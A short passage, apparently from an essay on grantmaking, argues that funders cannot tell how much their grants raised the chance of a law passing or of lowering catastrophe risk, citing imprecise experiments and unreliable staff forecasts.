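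Even this assumes that the funder knows which laws its grants caused. Process tracing can show that a grant probably contributed to one law, but not that the chance of this beforehand was 0.2% rather than 0.1%. Experiments are not precise enough either. The trial with Brazilian mayors had a standard error of 5.3 percentage points, 53 times the 0.1-point difference between those chances. Forecasts don't solve the problem, since Open Philanthropy's staff were wrong about nearly half of the few events they had considered more than 90% likely.

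The chance of a backfire is even harder to estimate. Nobody could observe whether a law had lowered the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%.
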